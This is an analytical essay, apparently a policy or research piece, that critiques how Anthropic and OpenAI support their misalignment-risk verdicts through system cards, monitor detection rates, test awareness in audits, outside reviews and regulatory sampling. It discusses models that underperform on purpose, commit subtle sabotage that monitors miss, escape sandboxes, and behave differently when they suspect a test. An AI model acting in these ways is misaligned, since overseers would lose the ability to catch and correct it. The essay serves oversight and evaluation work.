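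Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets and at reasoning without leaving a trace. It uses this belief to argue both that the model couldn't have hidden misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests and that it couldn't hide an attack from the monitors. If the belief is wrong, both arguments are weaker.

Suppose the belief has a 90% chance of being right. Each part of the case fails 5% of the time if the belief is right and 50% of the time if it is wrong, and in either case the two parts fail independently of each other. Each part then fails 9.5% of the time overall. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a 0.9% chance that both fail, but the correct figure is 2.7%, three times as high.

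Anthropic openly lists reasons to doubt its tests of secret-keeping, including that the model could have underperformed on purpose. It also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security work, and concluded that this standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It defends its verdict by arguing that the errors don't pose significant risks for a model at this level. That is plausible for blatant sabotage, which staff would probably notice while using the model, but harder to defend for subtle sabotage, the one kind of attack by coding agents that Anthropic doesn't expect its monitors to detect well.

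### How the verdict changed

Because "very low" has no number attached, readers can't tell how much the evidence changed it. Anthropic used the phrase in a pilot report in October 2025, again in its first regular risk report, and again for Mythos Preview:

| Date | Models | Verdict on misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
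| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |

In April the risk rose, but the main phrase describing it stayed the same. That phrase changed to "low" after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty. Events outside the monitors' planned tests therefore changed the verdict more visibly than any of the monitors' measured detection rates did.

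Later documents build on earlier ones. In its February report, Anthropic put its reasons for trusting automated evaluation and monitoring tools in an appendix on how closely Opus 4.6 resembled earlier models. By April it was giving less weight to arguments from similarity, because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up in ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 refers readers to the August risk report for the basis of its verdict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the next card's update on alignment risk as a "delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment. This avoids repetition, but it also means applying old error rates to new models unless somebody measures them again.

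The August risk report sets out its argument more explicitly than the April one. Anthropic supports the claim that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, two that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Combining these into "very unlikely" is reasonable only if the four rest on sufficiently separate grounds. Two of the four draw on experience with other models, one with earlier Claude models and the other with training processes designed to be adversarial, so both could be weaker for a new model that differs from all of those.

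Anthropic also included Claude's review of this risk assessment, which is automated evidence about the argument itself. As with automated red-teaming, a person can check any mistake Claude finds, but a review that finds none supports the argument only to the extent that Claude can spot flaws in an argument about Claude.

cheema makes a more specific complaint about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The 43% of audit transcripts that its judge scored as shaped by test awareness compares with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the audits.

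The missing number could matter a little or a lot. Suppose the model never misbehaves in the 43% of transcripts where suspecting a test influences it, and misbehaves in 1% of the rest. The audits would then show a rate of 0.57%. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the true rate is 1%, and the audits understate it by less than a factor of two. But the model may be most suspicious in the scenarios where it would otherwise misbehave most, and the error could then be far larger. In April, Anthropic instead relied mainly on its staff's real use of the model, which includes few such scenarios.

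### What outside reviewers could check

Outsiders can test a developer's tools only if they have access to them. In April, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic fixed some of them. The system detected the best attack about 0% of the time, which an internal test of easy cases would not have revealed.

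METR had much less material in October, when it reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who have only a report can find gaps in its reasoning or claims that go beyond its stated evidence, but without the monitor or the transcripts they can't discover that the monitor misses more than the report claims. Simula was in a similar position when it compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to assess the companies' reporting rather than the models.

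Anthropic also had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR says it didn't change any of its own conclusions during the publication process, which gives readers more reason to trust this review. But a veto can still distort the overall public record, because outsiders wouldn't see a review that a company had blocked. METR expects different terms in future, because it agreed to this review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators.

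OpenAI has started to give outsiders more access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess the alignment of OpenAI's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The plan includes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Assessors with this access could in principle plant failures in the traffic a monitor checks and count how many it catches, which readers of a finished report cannot do.

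OpenAI describes its approach as "defense in depth", or several layers of protection. The layers described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, start with sandboxes that contain models during research. OpenAI adds alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections when customers do. It also has its strongest models continually test the containment. If the models find no way out, the strength of that evidence depends on how often they find known holes.

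OpenAI is more cautious about how strong a safety argument can currently be. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. That caution suits the evidence better than a confident verdict would, but somebody must still decide that the evidence is good enough to continue a training run.

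### Monitors with falling detection rates

The UK's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release and tracks the properties that make them easier to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that models are getting harder to monitor because many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning, for example, so they lose information if that reasoning stops reflecting what the model is doing.

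A detection rate measured on an older model will usually be too high for a newer one, so a failure rate corrected with it will be too low.

A developer could partly make up for this with a better monitor. Anthropic reports that detection of completed hidden tasks rose from 70% to 93% when it let its main monitor reason before giving a verdict. But detection fell from 6 of 7 to 5 of 7 on the internal transcripts of reckless behaviour, a difference that could easily be chance. An upgrade that helps on one test set may not help on another, so the new monitor needs its own validation.

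UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. The institute's accompanying introduction for general readers, *Technical primer* (2026), adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood. The institute tests these systems itself, and its assessment supports discounting a lack of alerts from a monitor unless somebody has recently tested that monitor on the model in question.

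### What official guidance asks for

Under official guidance, developers should show that their measurements are sound, but they can decide how. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to rigorous evaluations. The results should be accurate for the setting tested, carry over to other settings, and be reproducible. Accuracy is hard to show if an automated judge's error rates are unknown, and it is hard to show that results carry over if the judge was validated only on an older model. The code sets no minimum sensitivity for such judges.

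The code also asks signatories to give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office requests them. Five samples are enough to show an official what a test looks like, but too few to estimate how often a judge misses failures. If a model fails 2% of the time, there is only about a 10% chance that five random transcripts include any failures. The right to request more samples is much more useful, because with 300 random transcripts that the judge didn't flag, officials could run the same check that a developer can.

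In its voluntary 2023 framework for managing AI risks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to evaluate and document how effective their testing metrics and processes are. In a 2024 companion document on generative AI, NIST also suggests building "measurement error models" for the metrics that developers use before release. For a judge that flags unsafe transcripts, the simplest such model is the equation that relates the flagged share to sensitivity, specificity and the true failure rate. Anthropic's April report provides some of the numbers for that equation, in the form of detection rates on a dozen or so test sets. To complete it, Anthropic would also need people to label a random sample of the real traffic that its monitors flagged and another of the traffic that they didn't.
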